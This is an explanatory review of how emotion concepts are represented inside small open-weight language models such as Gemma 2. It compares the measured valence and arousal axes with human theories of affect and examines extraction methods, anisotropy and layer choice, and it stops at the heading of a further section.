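# Emotion representations in small language models: how closely they match human affect, and what would make them universal

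## The claim and the human models of emotion behind it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. While it runs, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and some directions in the space of those lists correspond to emotion concepts such as joy, dread or boredom. Researchers can collect these directions for dozens of emotions and measure how close together they lie. The arrangement resembles a map of human emotions that psychologists drew decades earlier. Pleasant emotions fall on one side and unpleasant ones on the other, and agitated emotions separate from calm ones, though less reliably. The resemblance appears even in models small enough to run on a good home computer, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 call the arrangement universal.

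Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, built a direction for each of 171 emotions in each of six versions of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. The emotions differed most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant, and their positions on it correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at .71 to .78, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The next most important line tracked how activated or calm an emotion is, with correlations of .36 to .67.

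Results from other models are similar. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) covers the small models APERTUS-8B and GEMMA-4-E4B, where the correlation for pleasantness peaks at .76 and .83. The correlation for activation reaches at most .45, and stays below .21 on stories that Apertus wrote. Hollowell's earlier paper on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), reports .72 for pleasantness and .67 for activation. Sofroniew and colleagues had found .81 and .66 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Although the two activation figures are close, Hollowell did not count that result as replicated, because it held only with the full set of emotions and late in the network.

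Does the structure inside the models match human affect, meaning both how people feel and how they think about feelings? And is it universal, meaning that any model trained in any language would develop it? Both answers depend on which account of the structure of human affect one accepts, and psychologists have argued about that for more than half a century.

### Activations, vectors and components

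The small language models in this literature have roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, though there is no agreed cut-off between small and large models. They are open-weight models, which means their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and read their internal states.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 26 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter version has 42. Each layer updates a list of a few thousand numbers for each token. The updated list is the token's activation at that layer. We can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, much as a latitude and a longitude give a point on a map.

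A vector is a list of numbers treated as an arrow, with a length and a direction. To get the emotion vector for boredom, Hollowell averaged a model's activations over stories about boredom, at a layer two thirds of the way up the model. He then subtracted the average over stories about all 171 emotions and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text.

As a toy example, suppose that a model represented each token with two numbers instead of a few thousand, and that its average activation was (6, 4) on stories about excitement, (6, 2) on stories about contentment and (3, 3) on stories about misery. Subtracting the average of the three, (5, 3), gives the emotion vectors (1, 1) for excitement, (1, −1) for contentment and (−2, 0) for misery.

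The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Here, excitement and contentment have a cosine of 0, and misery has a cosine of about −.71 with each of them. The raw averages, before the subtraction, would have given misleadingly high values of .96 for excitement and contentment and .98 for excitement and misery, because what all the stories had in common outweighed their differences.

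Principal components describe how a set of vectors spreads out. The first, PC1, is the line along which the vectors spread most, and PC2 is the line of greatest spread at right angles to it. In the toy case, the squared positions add up to 6 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical axis, and no tilted line gives a larger sum than 6. So PC1 is the horizontal axis, with 75 percent of the variance, and PC2 is the vertical axis, with 25 percent. PC1 separates misery from the two pleasant emotions, and PC2 separates excitement from contentment.

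Researchers name these lines themselves. They call PC1 a "valence axis" when positions along it correlate highly with human ratings of valence. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of .75 leaves about 44% of the variance along PC1 unexplained by the ratings.

The toy case is misleading because three points always lie in a plane, so two components had to account for all the variance. With 171 emotions, they need not. In Hollowell's six models, PC1 and PC2 together account for only 40 to 45 percent of the variance, so a map of those two components leaves out more than half of the variation among the emotion vectors.

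### Russell's circle

James Russell, then a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, created the map. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled sketching schemas of emotion on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant. He was trying to make sense of the emotional impact of places, and a list of hundreds of emotions was too unwieldy. Intuition alone led him to a circle with similar emotions near each other.

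Most psychologists believed something else when he published his evidence. Studies of self-reported mood had typically ended with six to twelve separate factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation, each free to rise or fall independently of the rest. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, found it odd that sadness should have nothing to do with elation. He proposed two axes, each with opposite ends: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Emotion concepts then fall around a circle, the circumplex, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. (The toy vectors above point to 45°, 315° and 180°, which are the places of excitement, contentment and misery.)

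To test this, Russell asked 36 undergraduates to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then place the category names around a circle so that opposites faced each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he predicted. The median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was .80, although one student's was only .19. All 28 words fell along the circle in a sensible sequence. Russell repeated the exercise with a scaling method that uses judged similarity and doesn't assume a circle, and with direct ratings on the two axes. He also ran a principal-components analysis of 343 people's reports of their current feelings.

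In the circumplex model, beyond varying in valence and arousal, emotions lie on bipolar axes, so that more pleasure means less displeasure, and emotion words form a circle, each defined by its mixture of the two dimensions. Russell suggested that they form a circle because emotion words have fuzzy borders that overlap with their neighbours' all the way round. Correlations like Hollowell's are evidence about the axes but not the circle, because they could be just as high if a model's emotion vectors formed two clumps or filled the disc.

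Russell and his colleagues later distinguished core affect from prototypical emotion episodes. The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* describes core affect as a person's most basic feeling at a given moment, and a prototypical emotion episode as something larger. A person can feel bad and keyed up without knowing what about. Fear of a dog also involves the dog, a judgment that it is dangerous, and an urge to get away. The two axes describe only the core affect in that episode, and other parts of the theory cover the rest.

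Fear and anger show why another axis might still be useful. Both are unpleasant and agitated, and *afraid* and *angry* sit side by side in Russell's plot. In 1977, Russell and Albert Mehrabian had already obtained reliable ratings of emotion terms on a third scale, dominance, which is how much control a person feels. An angry person usually feels more control than a frightened one.

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words of every kind on scales such as warm–cold and soft–hard, a method known as the semantic differential. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) recounts that, in many countries, ratings of hundreds of items on dozens of scales could be reduced to three dimensions with little loss. These were evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), which correspond to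 valence, dominance and arousal.

That correspondence makes it harder to read a valence axis as a sign of something emotional, because Osgood's factors describe words in general, *winter* as much as *grief*. Kozlowski and colleagues found the same kind of structure in the embedding table of Gemma 3, which holds the fixed vector for each token before any layer runs. They placed 301 ordinary words on 28 scales inside the model and compared the result with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from .3 to .7 across scales, and three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance. A model may therefore have a general axis from bad to good, and the valence axis among its emotion vectors may be that same axis, measured only on emotion words.

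### Accounts that do not start from two axes

Another tradition starts from distinct kinds of emotion. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) reports that early theorists who drew on Darwin held that a small number of universal emotions give rise to all the others, as primary colours do. Many of them thought that these emotions had evolved in mammalian brains. Paul Ekman counted six basic emotions and Robert Plutchik eight. Their lists also appear in applied research such as *Understanding Morning Emotions by Analyzing Daily Wake-Up Alarm Usage*, which cites both along with Russell's circle, then settles on nine categories of its own, including *refreshed*. On the basic-emotion view, fear is defined by a mechanism of its own, and its position on a map of valence and arousal is only a superficial fact about it.

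Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event: whether it helps or harms their goals, whether they expected it, who is to blame, and whether they can do anything about it. The same loss leads to anger if somebody caused it and sadness if nobody did. Some of these theorists think the evaluations cause the emotion, while others think the emotion consists of them. On either view, the natural dimensions for describing emotions include certainty and control, and arousal is one of several bodily consequences.

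Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion rejects the dedicated mechanisms. In constructionist theories like hers, people learn emotion concepts such as "anger" from their culture and use them to make sense of the basic signals that keep the body in balance. Those signals supply valence and arousal. Barrett also stresses how much instances of one emotion differ. Anger can feel unpleasant or pleasant, and it can go with preparing to attack or with feeling defeated. The usual method with language models averages out this variation, which Barrett considers the main fact about emotions. Each of Hollowell's emotion vectors, for example, is an average over 1,200 stories.

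### Whether two dimensions are enough

In *The Structure of Current Affect* (1999), Barrett and Russell write that "the number of dimensions required to describe affect is two." Their review lists the number of dimensions among four central issues in the field, along with bipolarity, the circular shape and the definition of activation.

Fontaine et al. (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, needed four dimensions to represent the similarities and differences among emotion words in each of three languages. In order of importance, these were pleasantness, potency or control, arousal, and unpredictability. They compared the words by how well 144 features apply to each one, rather than by asking how similar two words are. The features covered six components of emotion: appraisals of events, bodily changes, facial and vocal expression, action tendencies, subjective experience,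 and attempts at regulation.

Long before Fontaine et al., Russell acknowledged that studies of emotion words often find extra dimensions, but he objected that each explains little variance and that researchers disagree about what they mean. When he examined these dimensions in 1978, they seemed to concern what people believe about the causes and consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself. The same objection could apply to Fontaine et al., since appraisals of events are beliefs about causes and action tendencies are close to consequences. Studies that include those features will find more dimensions than studies that leave them out.

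The ranking is harder to explain away. If potency ranks above arousal, it is not a minor dimension, and anyone who drops it while keeping arousal needs to justify that choice. The ranking also affects how language models are judged, because a model whose PC2 tracked potency would match the map of Fontaine et al. but not Russell's.

For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner collected people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, a reanalysis of the same ratings, describes how 853 participants gave them. Some answered yes or no for each of 34 emotion categories, with nine to 17 people per clip. Others rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, including valence and arousal.

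It took 27 dimensions to account for the categories that viewers reliably reported. The category answers also captured most of the information in the 14 scales, while the scales left much of the category answers unexplained. For example, knowing that a clip filled viewers with awe makes it possible to guess roughly how pleasant and arousing it was, but knowing how pleasant and arousing it was is a poor guide to whether viewers felt awe. Some categories blended gradually into others, from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and from calmness to aesthetic appreciation to awe.

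Barrett and colleagues objected that the statistical method, canonical correlation analysis, confirms categories the researchers put in beforehand. They recommended a conventional factor analysis, which keeps only dimensions shared by more than one item. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, answered that their method is unsupervised, and that the conventional one cannot detect a single category, such as awe, that differs from every other. They seem right about the method, but 34 yes-or-no questions cannot yield more than 34 dimensions, so the number 27 depends partly on the list of questions. Language-model studies have the same problem on a larger scale, because the number of components they can find depends on how many emotion words the researchers put in.

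The more lasting part of the reply is that it separates three questions people tend to confuse. Dimensionality is how many independent varieties of emotion there are. Structure is whether emotional states form clusters or gradients along those dimensions. Conceptualization is whether categories such as awe or general scales such as valence describe the states better. Results from a language model can fit Russell's account on one question and Cowen and Keltner's on another without contradiction. For instance, a strong valence axis is compatible with needing 27 dimensions.

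Valence still has a special place in this richer kind of data. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* compares emotions that people had in response to stories, to videos and in ordinary life. In all three settings, valence forms one continuous gradient across the whole space of experiences. Other dimensions also vary smoothly, but in no single direction. Extremely pleasant and extremely unpleasant experiences are both more arousing than neutral ones. Arousal therefore depends partly on how far an experience is from neutral, which makes it a poor candidate for an axis fully independent of valence.

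### What people share across languages

Most of this evidence comes from a few industrialised countries, so it is of little use for judging whether the human structure is universal. Jackson and colleagues used dictionaries to study this question. Languages sometimes use one word for two concepts, which linguists call colexification, and they tend to do so when speakers find the concepts similar. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Jackson and colleagues gathered such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and built a network for each of 20 language families, with strong links between concepts that often share a word. They then looked for communities, which are groups of concepts more tightly linked to each other than to the rest.

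The communities of emotion concepts differed greatly between language families. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, pairs of families averaged .09, or .22 among only the pairs that beat chance in a permutation test. Colour concepts scored .35 and .41 on the same measures, so the low figures for emotion are not just an artifact of the method. Anxiety is grouped with fear in Tai-Kadai languages but is closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages. Some Austronesian languages have one word for pity and love. Families that are geographically closer have more similar emotion groupings, as one would expect if contact and common ancestry shape the concepts.

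Underneath this variation they found something common. Jackson and colleagues tested how well six properties predict which community a concept belongs to, by removing each property from a statistical model and measuring how much the fit worsened:

| Property removed | Average loss of fit (AIC points) |
|---|---|
| Valence | 323.5 |
| Activation (arousal) | 208.8 |
| Approach or avoidance | 35.8 |
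| Certainty | 30.3 |
| Dominance | 26.2 |
| Sociality | 7.4 |

Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families for which the analysis worked, and activation in the other six. This is probably the best support for calling the two axes universal in people, and it favours Russell's pair over the potency-first order of Fontaine et al. One weakness is that the scores for the six properties came from 200 online participants, who rated each concept once for all languages. If *pity* is a warmer feeling in some Austronesian languages than it is for those raters, the analysis would miss the difference.

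Given this result, the easier test for a language model is to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions and aroused from calm ones, as nearly all human languages do. Matching which emotions people consider closely related is harder. People disagree about this, so a model can at most match the speakers of a particular language.

There is also some evidence from brain imaging. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) scanned 18 people who watched one facial expression morph into another, or read one phrase after another, while tracking changes in valence and arousal. Each trial amounted to a movement in some direction across Russell's plane. When animals move through physical space, certain cells fire in a hexagonal grid, and in a brain scan this should appear as a signal that repeats every 60 degrees of direction. Ma and Kragel found this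 pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing information for decisions. Activity was more similar for directions that lined up with the grid than for those that did not (.080 against .073), and no other periodicity they tried gave the effect. An earlier study by the same laboratory, described in Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way*, found more information about emotion categories in the hippocampus and more about the relations between them in the prefrontal region.

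The effect and the sample are both small. Ma and Kragel did not find the effect in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best established, although the scanner signal was weaker there. The task also told participants to attend to valence and arousal, so the brain may not organise emotions along those two axes without that instruction.

### What a rating norm measures

Almost every numerical comparison between a language model's emotion vectors and human emotion depends on a norm, a list of words with the average rating that a group of people gave each one. Hollowell used Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which cover 45 of his 171 emotions. Other researchers use ANEW, which has pleasure, arousal and dominance ratings for about a thousand English words, or the norms that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013 for nearly 14,000. The procedure is much the same for all of them. Participants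 see one word at a time and rate it on a scale such as unpleasant to pleasant.

A person who rates *grief* as unpleasant is reporting what they know about the concept, not their own grief. In his 1980 word studies, Russell explicitly wanted people to rely on their internal representation of affect rather than how they felt at the time, so he analyzed 343 people's current moods as a separate test. Cowen and Keltner's viewers come closer to felt emotion because they reported their own reactions, though still in words. Norms also average the ratings of people who disagree.

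Norms are still a reasonable yardstick for a language model. A model learns from text, and norms record what words mean to people who read them, so the two can be compared more directly than a model and a racing heart. But if the PC1 of a small model correlates with valence norms at .75, this shows only that the model's emotion concepts lie roughly in the order in which English-speaking raters would put them. It doesn't show whether the model or the raters have states that resemble a felt episode.

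"Matches human affect psychology" therefore has no single meaning. Psychologists disagree about the target, and each account asks for something different from a set of emotion vectors:

| Human account | What a model would have to show |
|---|---|
| Valence and arousal as main axes | PC1 and PC2 correlate with the two ratings |
| Russell's circumplex | Emotions also form a ring, in the predicted order, with opposites facing |
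| Fontaine et al. | Four dimensions matter, and potency comes before arousal |
| Basic emotions | Vectors gather in a handful of separate clusters |
| Cowen and Keltner | Around 27 dimensions, with gradients between the categories |
| Constructed emotion | Instances of one emotion vary widely with the situation, so their average describes few of them well |

Some of these exclude each other. For example, a model with six tight clusters cannot also have emotions spaced evenly around a ring. Hollowell's criterion for the core geometry is essentially the top row, which is also the least contested. Even Cowen and Keltner, who object to two-dimensional models, do not doubt that people can compare emotions by valence and arousal.

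## How emotion vectors are extracted from a model

Researchers need a set of emotion vectors to test any of these accounts on a language model, but they have no standard way to make one. They have to choose the texts, the tokens and layer to record, and what to subtract. The usual reference is a method that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). However, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reviews eight recent papers in the area and finds only one that follows it. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so the steps below are the ones Hollowell used to rebuild the method for Gemma 2.

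### From stories to vectors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total. Every emotion had the same topics, so the vector for fear shouldn't end up representing hospitals just because frightening stories are often set there. The stories had to show the emotion without naming it. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. He found none that used the emotion's own word. He was the only coder, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

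The model under study then reads each story as plain text. At each layer, Hollowell averages the activations of all tokens from the 50th onward, since by that point a story has usually made its emotion clear. Each story is now one point per layer. The emotion vector is then the difference between two averages:

*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − *M*

Here *m*(*e*) is the mean activation on stories about emotion *e*, *M* is the mean of all 171 means, and *v*(*e*) is the difference-of-means vector. The 171 vectors add up to zero. The vector for joy therefore describes how stories about joy differ from the average emotional story, which depends on the list of emotions. A list with more unpleasant emotions would move *M* towards the unpleasant side, further from joy.

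Stories about different emotions may still differ in ways that have little to do with emotion, such as sentence length or the amount of dialogue. To reduce this, the recipe has the model read emotionally neutral dialogues as well. Hollowell used 500 of them, found the principal components of the model's activations on them, and kept the top components that together explain half the variance. He then removed those components from every emotion vector. For a component that points along *u*, an arrow of length 1, the calculation is:

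*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

The dot is the same sum of products as in the cosine, and here it gives the length of *v* along *u*. Subtracting that much of *u* from *v* leaves a vector at right angles to *u*.

The toy model from the previous section can show why this matters if each token has a third number. Its average activation is now (6, 4, 5) for excitement, (6, 2, 1) for contentment and (3, 3, 0) for misery. The overall mean is (5, 3, 2), so the difference-of-means vectors are (1, 1, 3), (1, −1, −1) and (−2, 0, −2). Contentment and misery have a cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated. If neutral dialogues vary mostly in the third number, because it tracks how much of a text is speech, then *u* is (0, 0, 1), and removing it leaves (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). This changes the cosine between contentment and misery from 0 to −.71, and the cosine between excitement and contentment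 from −.52 to 0.

This cleaning removed 18 percent of the variance in the vectors from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Hollowell suspects that the removed components encode word frequency, length and formatting, but he did not measure this. If excited stories contain more exclamation marks because people use more of them when excited, the cleaning could remove part of what makes excitement distinctive.

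Hollowell built vectors from the embedding table alone, before any layer had run, and these show some sign of both effects. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, cleaning raised the correlation between PC1 and human valence ratings from .03 to .49 and lowered the correlation between PC2 and arousal ratings from .20 to .13.

The last choice is which layer to use. Sofroniew and colleagues say only that they used one "about two-thirds of the way through the model." Hollowell took this to mean layer 17 of 26 in the 2B model, 28 of 42 in the 9B and 31 of 46 in the 27B.

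The procedure assumes that an emotion shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the story is about, an assumption Barrett would doubt. Hollowell acknowledges that a single vector may capture blended or complex emotions poorly. The vector also doesn't record who in the story feels the emotion, or towards whom.

### Other ways to find the directions

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) applies a simpler version of difference of means to 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It covers 20 emotions plus *neutral*, using short passages that describe someone in the third person. Jeong records activations only at the last token of each passage, averages them for each of the 21 categories, and subtracts the mean of the 21 averages from each one. Jeong does not use neutral dialogues to clean the resulting vectors.

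Reading the last token makes sense because each token's activation can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last one can reflect the whole passage. Emotional information also seems to collect on tokens that carry little emotional meaning themselves. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* cites earlier work by Tigges and colleagues that found summaries of sentiment at punctuation marks and names. In its own tests, where Gemma 2 27B processed ordinary documents, at least 52 percent of the emotion vectors matched most strongly on a token with a structural rather than a conceptual role. Even in documents that contained the emotion's own word, the strongest match fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time.

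Besides emotion, a single token's vector carries information about the token itself and about what is likely to come next. Averaging over a few hundred tokens dilutes this other information. Findings from the embedding table show how much can depend on whether a study uses the last token or an average. At that stage, a full stop has the same vector in a happy text as in a sad one, and Zhang and Zhong, whose 2025 study Hollowell describes, could not detect emotion from the last token alone. Hollowell averaged over many tokens and found a moderate valence correlation in Gemma 2's table.

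For each model, Jeong then chose the layer where the 21 vectors have the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there. The rule probably does not measure this. Vectors that add up to zero and have equal lengths always have the same average cosine, however they are arranged. With 20 such vectors, the average is −1/19 whether they are evenly spaced around a circle or form two tight bundles of ten pointing in opposite directions. The average changes from layer to layer only because real emotion vectors differ in length. The rule chose layers between 35 and 58 percent of the way through the models, all earlier than Hollowell's two thirds, but nothing shows that emotions are most distinct in these layers.

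For singular value decomposition, researchers rewrite the same sentences to express different emotions, stack the model's activations into a table, and calculate the directions along which its rows vary most. If the rows are centred first, these are the principal components. The calculation doesn't use the emotion labels, so unlike difference of means, it can't impose categories that aren't there. It assumes that emotion is the main thing that varies between the rewritten sentences. If the angry versions are also shorter and ruder, the first direction may combine anger, length and rudeness. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2026) use synthetic sentences of this general kind and compare emotions by their order along the top components.

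Researchers can find emotion vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. The dictionary isn't specific to emotion, so researchers then search it for features that respond to emotional text. This method assumes that activations are sums of a few reusable features, and it works best if each emotion has its own feature. Some emotions apparently don't, since Hollowell, Presa and Teles de Oliveira (2026) could get instruction-tuned models to express joy and adoration only by strengthening several features together. A difference-of-means vector would combine those features without showing that there were several.

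A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an emotion label from an activation. Zhang and Zhong trained probes on about 400,000 texts derived from Reddit, labeled with six emotions and a neutral class. In models without further training, the probes picked the right label 69 to 76 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent by chance if the classes were equally common. Probes depend on their labels, which in this study came from a single language model.

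High accuracy is also weak evidence about geometry, because a probe can succeed by using a faint difference that barely affects the distances between emotions. The two-layer probes in this study didn't have to find a single direction for each emotion. In Gemma 2, Hollowell used a simple classifier to choose among all 171 emotions, and its accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less between the 2B and 27B models, while PC1's share of the variance fell by almost five points.

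### What happens when the recipe changes

Jeong tested how much the results depend on the extraction method by applying different methods to the same two models, the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One, the reading method, is described above. In another, the generation method, the model writes a story about each emotion, and the researcher records an activation from that story.

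To compare two recipes, Jeong calculates the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors within each recipe, which is 190 pairs for 20 emotions. Jeong then ranks each recipe's pairs from most to least similar and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that both recipes put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In the results below, "16-bit" and "8-bit" refer to how precisely the computer stores the model's numbers. People use 8-bit versions to fit a model into less memory.

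| Recipes compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading against generation, both 16-bit | .09 | .36 |
| Generation with eight settings changed | .02 | .03 |
| Generation at 16-bit against 8-bit | .22 | .53 |
| Reading at 16-bit against generation at 8-bit | .41 | .33 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that two laboratories could extract emotion vectors from the same model and describe unrelated geometries. Jeong draws roughly that conclusion and sensibly warns against reading much into a single correlation between two studies. But the problem may be smaller than the figures suggest, because they don't distinguish extraction methods that find different structures from methods that give noisy results.

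The two versions in the second row differ in eight settings, including the number of prompts, the number of stories per prompt, the maximum length, the token and layer recorded, and the baseline subtracted. Because all eight changed at once, we can't tell which of them matters. One version used five prompts with ten stories each. The other used a single prompt and a single story, so each emotion vector came from one piece of text. Such a vector will reflect the story's characters and setting as much as its emotion, and a second run of the same recipe would probably produce a different vector.

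Even the larger version may have had less distinct text than it seems, because it used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The ten stories for each prompt should therefore be identical unless something else in the prompts varied. Jeong doesn't report how closely either version's results match when it is repeated on new stories, so the .02 is hard to interpret.

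Jeong also describes the small version's precision inconsistently. In one place it runs at 8-bit and is identical to the 8-bit recipe in the third row, but elsewhere it runs at 16-bit. The small version and that recipe can't be identical, because their agreement with the same comparison set differs (.02 versus .22). If the small version did run at 8-bit, the second row mixes a change of precision with the eight changes of protocol.

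Another odd result in the Mistral column is that the reading vectors agree better with the 8-bit generation vectors (.41) than with the 16-bit ones (.09), even though the 16-bit comparison removes the difference in precision. This wouldn't happen if precision and method were separate sources of disagreement that simply added up. Noise in the 16-bit generation vectors could explain it. Jeong's conclusion that a combined comparison can mislead in either direction holds regardless.

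With enough text, a recipe can give very stable results. Hollowell redrew each emotion's 1,200 stories at random, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the vectors a thousand times for each model. When he compared pairs of the resulting similarity tables, at least 95 percent of the pairs had a cosine of .9976 or higher. Cosine is a more lenient measure than Jeong's, but the gap between their results is far too large for that to be the main reason. Hollowell's figure doesn't show whether a different recipe would give the same table.

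His results on precision also look very different from Jeong's. Vectors extracted at 16-bit and 32-bit precision had an average cosine of at least .999994 in all three sizes of Gemma 2, and switching to another type of processor moved them by only a few parts in a thousand. The software also seems to matter little, since the vectors had a cosine of .999998 when Jeong read the same layer of Llama 3.2 3B with two code libraries.

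These findings are compatible with the third row of the table. Reducing a model to 8 bits is a much coarser change than reducing it from 32 bits to 16. Also, both versions of the model read the same stories in Hollowell's tests, whereas each version wrote its own in Jeong's. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which can make the rest of the story diverge. The .22 for Mistral therefore probably includes a difference in what the model wrote, as well as any difference in how it represents emotions. Running the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on the same finished texts would separate these effects.

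### When all activations point the same way

Comparing models is also harder because in some of them, activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the text is about, a property called anisotropy. Jeong measures it as the average cosine between activations on 20 plain sentences such as "Today is Tuesday." A value near 1 means the sentences are hard to tell apart by direction. Across the 12 models, the average ranges from .49 in the instruct version of Mistral 7B to .997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, and it tends to be lower in larger models.

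If each activation is the sum of a part that all sentences share and a perpendicular part specific to the sentence, an anisotropy of .49 means the two parts are about equally long. At .997, the sentence-specific part is about an eighteenth as long as the shared part.

The similarity table of Gemma-3 1B base correlates only weakly with those of the other 11 models, at .17 to .25, and even the correlation with its own instruct version is only .19. Jeong argues that this reflects unreliable measurement rather than an unusual arrangement of emotions, and recommends distrusting any comparison that involves a model with an anisotropy above about .95. That threshold is only a rough guide, since the instruct version has an anisotropy of .98 and still correlates with the five larger model families at .53 to .63.

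Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by adjusting each model's similarity table, subtracting a baseline based on the model's anisotropy from every entry and dividing by the spread of the entries. This didn't change the result, because shifting and rescaling a whole table can't affect the correlation. For example, subtracting .90 from .90, .94 and .98 and dividing by .04 gives 0, 1 and 2, which are in the same order, and a rank correlation uses only the order. The Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because it already subtracts each table's mean and divides by its spread.

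A correction has to come earlier or be less uniform. Jeong suggests, but did not test, removing the dominant directions from the activations before calculating any cosines, applying a non-linear function to the entries, or adjusting both tables together. For a rank correlation, the function would also have to change the order of the entries, which taking logarithms, for example, would not do.

The first option seems the most promising, but that depends on what is going wrong. Subtracting the overall mean already removes whatever all the activations share, as in the first toy example. A large shared part is therefore harmless on its own, but it causes problems if the numbers are stored with too little precision to preserve the small differences around it, or if a few dimensions are so large, and vary so much between texts, that they outweigh the rest.

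Both could be true of Gemma-3 1B base. Its calculations break down at 16-bit precision from about layer 12 onward, and Jeong took the vectors from layer 9, not far below. Jeong recommends a rerun in a more robust number format. On the second possibility, the cosines in the model's similarity table have a standard deviation of .33, against .09 to .13 in the five larger families. Random noise spread evenly over the model's 1,152 dimensions would give cosines close to zero, with a standard deviation of about .03, so a few dominant dimensions would fit the observed spread better.

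Hollowell found that a few dominant dimensions made emotion readings in Gemma 2 9B look completely reorganised between the base and instruct models. He measured how closely each of the 171 emotion vectors matched each model's activations on neutral dialogues, after subtracting that model's average activation. The two sets of readings correlated at −.12 with all 3,584 dimensions included, at .77 without the single dimension that varied most, and at .96 without 21 dimensions. Leaving out 21 dimensions at random never had this effect in 200 attempts.

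Removing dominant directions can therefore help. The neutral-dialogue step in Sofroniew and colleagues' recipe already makes this kind of correction, although they introduced it to deal with confounds. As before, the risk is that a dominant direction may carry some information about emotion, in which case removing it would make models look more or less alike for the wrong reason.

### One layer can change the result

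The choice of layer also affects how closely the results match human ratings, even between adjacent layers. Two thirds of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. The base model's PC2 correlates with human arousal ratings at .50 in layer 17 and .66 in layer 18.

The arousal axis appears stronger in larger models at layer 17, where the 27B model reaches .67, but the difference almost disappears at layer 18. Hollowell had planned the layer 18 check in advance, and he treats the effect of model size on arousal as tentative. He suggests measuring arousal over a range of layers instead of a single one.

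The jump probably doesn't mean that layer 18 contains much more information about arousal. PC2 and PC3 account for similar shares of the variance, so a small change in the vectors can rotate the axes or swap their order. Together, the two components predict arousal ratings about equally well in all six models, with correlations of .73 to .75. Changing the list of emotions, like changing the layer, can move arousal between components. When Hollowell recalculated the components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved from PC2 to PC3 in every model, so a study that looks for arousal only on PC2 might miss it.

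Other researchers disagree about which depth is best, partly because they are looking for different things. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* summarises several of their studies. Tak and colleagues (2025) found that the processing behind emotion inference is concentrated around the middle layers, and Zhang and Zhong also found the clearest emotion geometry there. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tested whether a model's emotion representations stay consistent across datasets and found a consistent one in later layers. These results can all be right, because the layer where emotions are easiest to tell apart in one collection of texts may still encode a good deal about that collection, such as its topics and style, and a later layer may encode less of this. Consistency across datasets is the more relevant test for a claim about universal structure,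 and neither Jeong's rule for choosing a layer nor the two-thirds rule includes it.

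## How far the main axes match human ratings

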